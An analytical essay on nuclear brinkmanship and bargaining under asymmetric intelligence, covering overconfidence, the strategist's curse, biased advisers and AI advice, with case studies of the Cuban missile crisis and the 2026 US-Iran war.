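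A rival with a resolve of 19% has even more reason to doubt a challenge. Hardly any state could outlast it, so 57% of the challenges it receives come from mistakes, and it would outlast the challenger slightly more than half the time. So the most resolved rivals are right to be the least impressed by a challenge from a state with excellent intelligence.

A rival that accepts it is less resolved could instead try to raise its resolve. Suppose its leader vows in public not to give way, so that giving way would now mean a loss of 1.5. The rival's resolve rises from 10% to 2.5/10, or 25%, above the informed state's 20%. If the informed state sees this in time, it withdraws. But it can make a similar vow, which would raise its own resolve to 50%. The vow has a larger effect on the informed state because it fears disaster less. The rival would again be less resolved, but it would now run a 25%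 risk before giving way.

An informed state might try to avoid this by picking disputes that matter little to its rival, and that could work for a while. But after several defeats, the rival might see the next small dispute as a test of whether it will always give way, and accept far more risk than the dispute itself seems to justify.

### Resolve, risk and military strength

When neither side knows the other's resolve, the more resolved side does not always win. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that a state may even become less likely to prevail as its resolve grows, and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that in every game in a broad class they call "contests of nerves", more resolved states run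 greater risks and expect to do better.

The two findings may be compatible, because Kenkel and Schram compare states whose resolve is private. A state that is secretly more resolved can copy a less resolved state's behaviour and fare at least as well. An opponent that knows about the extra resolve may change its behaviour and remove the advantage.

In one of Kenkel and Schram's examples, a defender can answer a challenge mildly or forcefully. The mild answer secures 40% of the prize with a 5% risk of war, and the forceful one secures 75% with a 20% risk. A more resolved defender, which values war at −1, prefers the forceful answer, while a less resolved one, which values war at −2, prefers the mild answer. In a second example, the answers are costly measures such as a blockade or arms for an ally, and the more resolved defender can carry out the mild one at much lower cost. The more resolved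 defender now chooses the mild answer and its 5% risk, while the less resolved one chooses the forceful answer and its 20% risk. An intelligence agency that judged rivals' resolve by the risks they had run in the past could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Military strength also matters in the second example. In a later article, Powell noted that standard accounts of brinkmanship give the military balance almost no role, largely by assumption. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models conventional wars that are more likely to turn nuclear by accident the longer they last, and evenly matched armies fight longest. With one set of numbers from the paper, a war between equals ends in a nuclear exchange 9% of the time, while a war that one side has a 90% chance of winning does so 3.5% of the time. If satellites and AI made the informed state's army much more effective,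 a limited war might carry less nuclear risk, and the informed state might be more willing to start one.

Superior intelligence could also weaken some nuclear threats. An appendix to Schram's paper criticises Powell's later model for assuming that a state can visibly set the level of nuclear risk, since a government could claim to have adopted a dangerous alert procedure without doing so. An informed state could find out whether the claim was true, so a rival that wanted to frighten it would have to actually create the danger.

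### Learning one's own stakes

A state may be unsure of its own resolve because it does not know what winning would be worth. Constantine Sorokin and Eyal Winter examine this in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*. In their model, giving way is worth 1, prevailing is worth 1 plus the state's stake in the dispute, and disaster leaves both sides with nothing. Each side decides how much accumulated risk to bear before giving way. When the stakes are equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the chance that one side gives way before disaster is:

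| Highest possible stake | Neither side knows its own stake | Each side knows its own stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 |

Higher stakes make disaster more likely because both sides hold on longer. Better self-knowledge makes disaster less likely, although it does not make the two sides more cautious on average. A side gives way sooner if it learns it has little to gain and holds on longer if it learns it has a lot to gain. The earlier concessions affect the risk more because the crisis ends as soon as either side gives way.

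When only one side learns more, the effect depends on how good each side's information was to begin with. If both sides start with equally good information, a small improvement on one side raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement on both. Nobody has proved that a large one-sided improvement also helps, though Sorokin and Winter found no exception in numerical searches.

When one side is better informed, giving the other side more information can make peace less likely. In one example, stakes run from 0 to 1. One side knows its own stake exactly, and the other knows little more about its own than the average. The poorly informed side gives way almost immediately against most opponents, so the chance of peace exceeds 0.9999. If that side learned its exact stake, it would sometimes hold out, and the chance of peace would fall to 0.873.

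In Sorokin and Winter's model, each side learns only about its own stake, and because the two stakes are independent, it learns nothing about its opponent's. The results therefore don't show that learning a rival's resolve makes peace more likely. They would apply to a government that used better forecasting to work out what a disputed strait was worth to it, but not to one that read its rival's cables.

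Chen's *Know thy enemy* (2025) studies learning an opponent's stake in contests where both sides pay for their efforts, win or lose. The side with more accurate information about its opponent wins more often for the same expected effort, and being spied on does not hurt the other side. If neither can observe how accurate the other's information is, both may choose not to gather any. These results are more encouraging than the take-it-or-leave-it example, in which the informed state gained largely at its rival's expense. But in Chen's contests each side bears only the cost of its own effort, whereas in a nuclear crisis both face the same disaster. The model therefore does not show whether spying on a rival's resolve makes that disaster more or less likely.

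### The Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly moving about forty nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, chose a crisis he expected to win, but he misjudged President Kennedy. According to Dixit and colleagues, he expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place. He planned to reveal them in late November and use them to force a settlement over Berlin.

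Better intelligence about Kennedy might not have corrected the mistake, because he had not decided what he would do. When he saw photographs of the missile sites on 16 October, he and his advisers at first considered only military attacks. Defense secretary Robert McNamara thought the missiles changed the military balance "not at all". National security adviser McGeorge Bundy first favored doing nothing and then a surprise air strike. By 20 October most of the group preferred a naval blockade, which Kennedy announced on the 22nd.

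For those six days the United States had a secret advantage, because Soviet troops in Cuba had seen the American spy planes but had not told Moscow. As late as 18 October Kennedy was discussing a timetable for air strikes that weekend, so he might well have chosen a more dangerous course if he had needed to respond at once. Secrecy probably made this crisis safer by giving the informed side time to change its mind.

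Washington knew much less about Soviet resolve. On 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, the Presidium, the highest Soviet decision-making body, decided not to let the crisis lead to war. By the 25th it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it would also look for a better deal. Khrushchev offered those terms in a private letter on the 26th.

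Khrushchev then increased his demands. The American navy had boarded only one ship and let it pass after a brief inspection, and the columnist Walter Lippmann had suggested trading the missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey. Khrushchev took both as signs of caution, and on the 27th he publicly demanded the trade in a second letter. The Presidium had approved both letters, but Kennedy's advisers thought that hard-liners had forced the second on Khrushchev, or even that he had lost control. The Americans became more willing to fight, and planned an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday.

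Khrushchev had accurate information about American caution, and acting on it brought the two sides closer to war. If Kennedy had known what the Presidium had decided, he could have held out for Khrushchev's first offer with much less fear. Instead he promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey. Removing the missiles was an information rent, but a small one, since they were obsolete and the United States already wanted to replace them with a submarine.

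The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect test of brinkmanship between equals. American reconnaissance had found only four operational missiles in the Soviet Union that could reach the United States, and the United States had many more that could reach Soviet targets. Still, the CIA's judgement that some of the missiles in Cuba were ready to fire weighed heavily on Kennedy. Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a contest in which either side could have given way first, and they find the risk of nuclear war "frighteningly high".

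Even if Kennedy had known Khrushchev's resolve, he would not have known how dangerous each step was. The Americans learned from surveillance only on 26 October that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. The Presidium had twice drafted orders allowing the Soviet commander there to use them if the Americans invaded, but cancelled the orders both times before sending them. On 27 October, air defences in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. If Kennedy had known that Khrushchev wanted a way out but had not known about the weapons, he might have pressed harder. In the worked example, a state with a resolve of 20% presses on because it expects an 8% risk. If undetected weapons raised the true risk to 30%, the state would be running more risk than it would accept to avoid backing down, even though it had judged its rival's resolve correctly.

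## Overconfidence in superior intelligence

Overconfidence means underestimating one's own error. A state that knows how far its estimate might be off can add a margin to its offer, but an overconfident state adds too small a margin or none.

Suppose the rival's cost of war is again anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The informed state estimates the rival's reservation point with an error of up to 0.02 in either direction, but it thinks the estimate is exact and offers that amount. The rival accepts if the estimate is too high, but refuses if it is too low, and the two then fight over a difference that may be only 0.01. War therefore follows half the time. Cutting the error to 0.002 would leave war just as likely, because the rival refuses any offer below its reservation point.

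| What the informed state has, and what it believes | Chance of war | Informed state's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligence, and knows it | 1 in 3 | 0.73 |
| An estimate within 0.02, and knows it | 0 | 0.83 |
| An estimate within 0.02, but thinks it is within 0.01 | 1 in 4 | 0.78 |
| An estimate within 0.02, but thinks it is exact | 1 in 2 | 0.72 |

The state that thinks its estimate is exact fights more often than a state with no intelligence at all and ends up slightly worse off. This is because it is less cautious than it would have been without an estimate.

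The result depends on the state leaving no slack in its offers. If it rounded them up by 0.01, errors smaller than that would do no harm. A refusal may also lead to more talks instead of war, which would give the state a chance to find its mistake. But a state that is sure of its estimate will probably take the refusal for a bluff.

### How well officials judge their own certainty

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Making every judgement with less certainty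 would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

An error of that size could easily cause a war. Suppose the informed state's advisers are 90% sure that the rival would accept 0.1, and think it would otherwise hold out for 0.2. Offering 0.2 leaves the state with 0.8 for certain. Offering 0.1 seems worth 0.87 on average, so the state offers 0.1. If such judgements are right only 57% of the time, the offer is really worth 0.77, and war follows 43% of the time.

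The survey measured quick intuitions, and agencies may do better when they work through a question. Mandel and Barnes, whose research the article cites, found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. But those analysts wrote for leaders, who often rely on their own intuition.

RSIS (2023) quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's conclusion that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. Such optimism may also have preceded many crises that ended peacefully, so this pattern does not show how much it contributed to these wars.

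Overconfidence can even benefit a state, as *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) found by simulating many competing states. The bargaining model suggests this is partly because an overconfident state can get a better offer. If the rival makes the offer and knows that the state sincerely puts its chance of winning at 0.8 instead of 0.7, the rival has to concede 0.7 instead of 0.6. But once the overestimate exceeds the combined costs of war, no offer can satisfy both sides. And when the overconfident state makes the offer, its optimism does not improve the terms.

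### The strategist's curse

A state can become too optimistic even if none of its analysts is biased. Suppose its planners compare many plans for a war and recommend the one with the highest estimated chance of success. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the recommended plan's estimate is likely to be too high. In 2015 the political scientist Dan Altman called this the strategist's curse and used it to explain why states enter wars with false hopes. It resembles the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

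Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that in any choice based on uncertain estimates, someone who takes the estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed.

The overestimate grows with the number of plans. If all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2.

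Suppose every plan gives the informed state a true 0.7 chance of winning, and its estimates of that chance have a standard deviation of 0.07. The whole prize is worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The rival would accept a 0.2 share, so the state can have 0.8 without a war. If the state compares 10 plans, the best appears to offer a 0.81 chance of victory, so war appears to be worth 0.71 and the state settles. If it compares 1,000 plans, the best appears to offer a 0.93 chance, so war appears to be worth 0.83 and the state attacks, although war is actually worth only 0.6.

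An AI system that can draft and score thousands of plans overnight would therefore need a larger correction than a small planning staff. The search may still be worthwhile, because some plans are better than others. If true chances of success vary as much as the errors do, half of a plan's apparent lead over the average is real. With standard deviations of 0.04 for both, the best of 10 plans has an estimated chance of success of 0.79 and a true chance of 0.74, while the best of 1,000 has an estimated chance of 0.88 and a true chance of 0.79. The longer search finds a better plan but also doubles the overestimate. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards one's prior expectation, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

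Errors that affect every plan equally do not add to the curse, but comparing plans does not reveal them. If all the plans assume that the enemy will collapse when its leader dies, they can all fail together.

The curse also applies when a state chooses its opponent. Suppose ten rivals have the same reservation point, and the informed state picks the one that looks weakest and offers exactly what it seems to require. The rival will refuse unless all ten estimates were too high, which happens one time in 1,024. With a single rival and errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, adding a margin of 0.035 to the offer kept the chance of war to 4%. Against the weakest-looking of ten rivals, the same margin leaves a chance of about one in three.

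### Advisers with their own aims

Leaders rarely gather intelligence themselves, and the people who do may have different goals. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, preliminary draft) models a leader who knows everything about the rival but depends on an intelligence agency to tell him how strong his own side is. The rival also knows how strong the leader's side is. Davis admits that a rival knowing more about a state's strength than its own leader would be unusual, but assumes it to isolate the effect of bad advice.

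Suppose the leader's state would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is middling, and would certainly lose if it is weak. War costs each side 0.1. If the agency reported honestly, the leader would offer the rival 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 respectively, and there would be no war. But suppose the agency values victory twice as much as the leader does. It still reports a weak army truthfully, because it does not want a hopeless war. But if the army is middling, it prefers war to a settlement that gives the state only half. It therefore reports that the army is strong, so that the leader will offer too little for the rival to accept.

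The leader knows about the bias but cannot correct for it. If strong and middling armies are equally common, a report of a strong army still leaves him with even odds that the army is strong. He then expects 0.55 from offering 0.2 and 0.5 from offering 0.5, so he offers 0.2 and fights half the time. With an honest agency, he would expect 0.65.

A leader who suspects his advisers of having other aims also has reason to ignore them when they are right. Davis speculates that this may partly explain why President Trump disregarded intelligence briefings in his first term. Leaders can also choose whose advice they hear. *Informing the Leader* argues that George W. Bush misjudged what would follow the invasion of Iraq partly because his government limited advice from the agencies best equipped to judge political conditions there.

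### Trust in AI advice

An AI adviser has no career to protect, but leaders may trust it too much or too little. In an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries could use AI advice in a national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Most heads of government probably know a little about AI, so they may also rely on it too heavily, though the experiment did not test them.

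People may also fail to notice when their AI performs poorly, as happened to the employees with the weaker agent in Anthropic's trading experiment. A good record can mislead too, because a leader who has seen AI systems match expert forecasters on public questions may trust the same system's estimate of the least a rival would accept, even though nobody has been able to check such estimates. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* warns that AI in weapons will increase time pressure and the risk of misperception. The article doesn't measure either effect, but hurried leaders would have to rely more on the kind of quick judgement that proved so unreliable in the survey of officials.

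### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian diplomats were negotiating over its nuclear programme. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the CIA had located Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, with "high fidelity", and the chance to kill him was decisive in their choice to strike immediately. The first strikes killed him and an estimated 40 other officials.

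Kelanic (2026), in *A security dilemma made worse*, writes that the Trump administration apparently expected a quick victory, in which either Iran's surviving leaders would give in or a popular uprising would replace them. Neither happened. Khamenei's successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, took over a government in which hardliners had gained power. Iran struck at least 13 countries and attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. A few hits were enough to persuade shipowners to avoid the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

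The attackers' knowledge of Iran's weapons was also less useful than it seemed. American bombs collapsed the entrances to underground missile bases, but Iran dug them out with bulldozers. American intelligence officials estimated that about 70% of Iran's missiles and launchers had survived, although Trump repeatedly said the missile force had been "obliterated".

Iran's past behaviour had encouraged optimism. In 2024 it fired missiles at Israel in measured waves, and in June 2025 it responded to American strikes on its nuclear sites in a way that seemed meant to avoid a wider war. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that some observers mistook this restraint for weakness, when Iran was keeping its options open and studying its opponents' missile defences. That interpretation benefits from hindsight. Iran may have had less reason to take risks when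 its government's survival was not at stake. Either way, its conduct in limited clashes was a poor predictor of how it would respond to an attack on its leaders.

Recent success elsewhere made the optimism worse. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid with little bloodshed. RUSI thinks this inflated Trump's expectations of what he could achieve in Iran. Toft, in *Overconfidence is the Achilles’ heel of leaders*, calls clean victories "dangerous teachers", because they suggest the next opponent will be as manageable as the last. Toft also reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright dismissed worries about oil supplies on the grounds that prices had barely moved during the fighting of June 2025.

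The threat to the strait affected what war would cost the United States, so misjudging Iran meant misjudging America's own reservation point. Suppose a state thinks it would win a war with probability 0.9 at a cost of 0.05. It values war at 0.85, so it rejects the 0.8 it could get from a rival that insists on 0.2. If its chance of winning is really 0.7 and its cost is 0.2, war is worth only 0.5. The state has turned down a settlement better than war, even though it knew exactly what its rival would accept.

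### Whether the intelligence was wrong or ignored

Another explanation is that the intelligence was sound and the president ignored it. RUSI, drawing on leaks to the press, reports that weeks before the war the CIA warned that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei. American intelligence officials thought Israeli plans to topple the government were "detached from reality". Ewers and Tabatabai write in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that American planners had tested scenarios like this one for decades, including the closure of the strait.

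According to *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026), two officials familiar with the early planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. They thought that placing naval forces there beforehand could probably have prevented the closure. Toft adds that Washington did not foresee how much military capacity Iran had rebuilt and dispersed since June 2025.

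These accounts are compatible if the government's experts knew about the danger and its leaders discounted it. The evidence for that is fairly strong, since American war planners had long considered the closure of the strait. But the leaks came from officials who had an interest in showing they had been right, and who may have left out warnings that proved wrong.

The experts also made mistakes of their own. Ewers and Tabatabai list several:

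- They expected Iran's allied militias to do much more.
- They thought Iran would spare Gulf states it did not see as involved, such as Oman, but it attacked all six on the first day.
- They mostly expected Iran to close the strait only as a last resort, because closing it would also stop Iran's own oil exports.

Instead, Iran closed the strait to its enemies, charged some other ships a toll and kept exporting its own oil, so closure hurt Iran much less than the experts had assumed. Iran had often discussed closing the strait but, as CSIS's *Iran's Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* points out, had never tried it, so there were no past closures to learn from.

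The best explanation therefore combines two errors. Leaders seem to have dismissed accurate warnings about the government's resilience and the strait, and the experts themselves misjudged how Iran would use its power. More satellites or intercepts would have done little to make leaders heed the warnings. In the bargaining model, the decision-maker's beliefs are the ones that matter, so a state whose leader ignores its intelligence agencies does not count as informed.

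Davis's model is also relevant, though the roles are partly reversed, because the American agencies seem to have been more cautious than the president. The president's distrust of the agencies would have made their warnings less effective. Israel, an ally, may be a closer match to the biased agency in the model. Toft notes that the United States relied heavily on Israeli sources, who had their own country's interests in mind. Washington had reason to check what it heard from a government that wanted more from the war, although this does not show that Israel misreported anything.

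### The state of the war in December 2026

The war has not produced a settlement. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum meant to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and end the blockade, but it collapsed about three weeks later. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two major diplomatic efforts had brought only temporary pauses.

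By 7 December talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). British maritime authorities had recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region since 4 December and classified five as attacks. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Trump argued that the blockade was choking Iran's economy and that he did not need a deal. Some traffic was moving, and the American military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf in recent months.

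Each government apparently expects to outlast the other, and at least one of them must be wrong. Iran may be overconfident too. Kelanic thinks some Iranian officials believed that the ability to build a nuclear weapon would deter an attack even if they never built one, but that ability helped to provoke two attacks. If the blockade eventually forces Iran to concede, the American judgement of Iran's resolve will look less mistaken than it does now.

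The opening strike also made any settlement harder to reach. The United States had now attacked Iran twice during negotiations, and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 6 December that "there is no trust". Precise intelligence had created a brief opportunity that the attacker valued more than continued talks, which is the first-strike problem described earlier. The strike may also have reduced the intelligence available to Washington in the future. Iran had suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after the strikes of June 2025, and Kelanic argues that governments have less reason to open their sites to inspectors if the inspectors' findings could guide an attack.

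### Correcting overconfidence

The simplest way for an agency to correct overconfidence is to record its forecasts as percentages and compare them with what happened. An agency that was right only 12 times out of 20 when it claimed to be 90% sure would almost certainly be overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20 forecasts. In the survey of officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Estimates of a rival's reservation point are much harder to check, so a state should assume that its errors there are at least as large as on questions it can check.

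The better-informed side can then offer somewhat more than its estimates suggest is needed, adding a larger margin if it is unsure how accurate they are. If it has picked the most promising of many plans or the weakest-looking of many rivals, it should also ask a team or an AI system that took no part in the choice for a fresh estimate. The selection will not have inflated this second estimate unless it repeats the errors of the first.

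Padding would not have covered an error as large as expecting Iran's government to collapse. To catch a mistake like that, a leader needs people who will challenge the assumption itself. In the example based on Davis's model, a second agency that wanted only the best deal for the state would truthfully report that the army was middling. The leader would then know that the first agency was exaggerating, and could avoid the war.

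Dissent helps only if officials can voice it without being punished and the leader has to consider it. In 2025 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after a leaked assessment from his agency contradicted Trump's account of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme. RUSI thinks the contradiction played a larger part in his removal than the leak. A legislature could require the president to answer the strongest dissenting assessment in writing before starting a war. The president could still reject the assessment but would have to read it, and investigators could later compare the forecast in the written answer with what happened.
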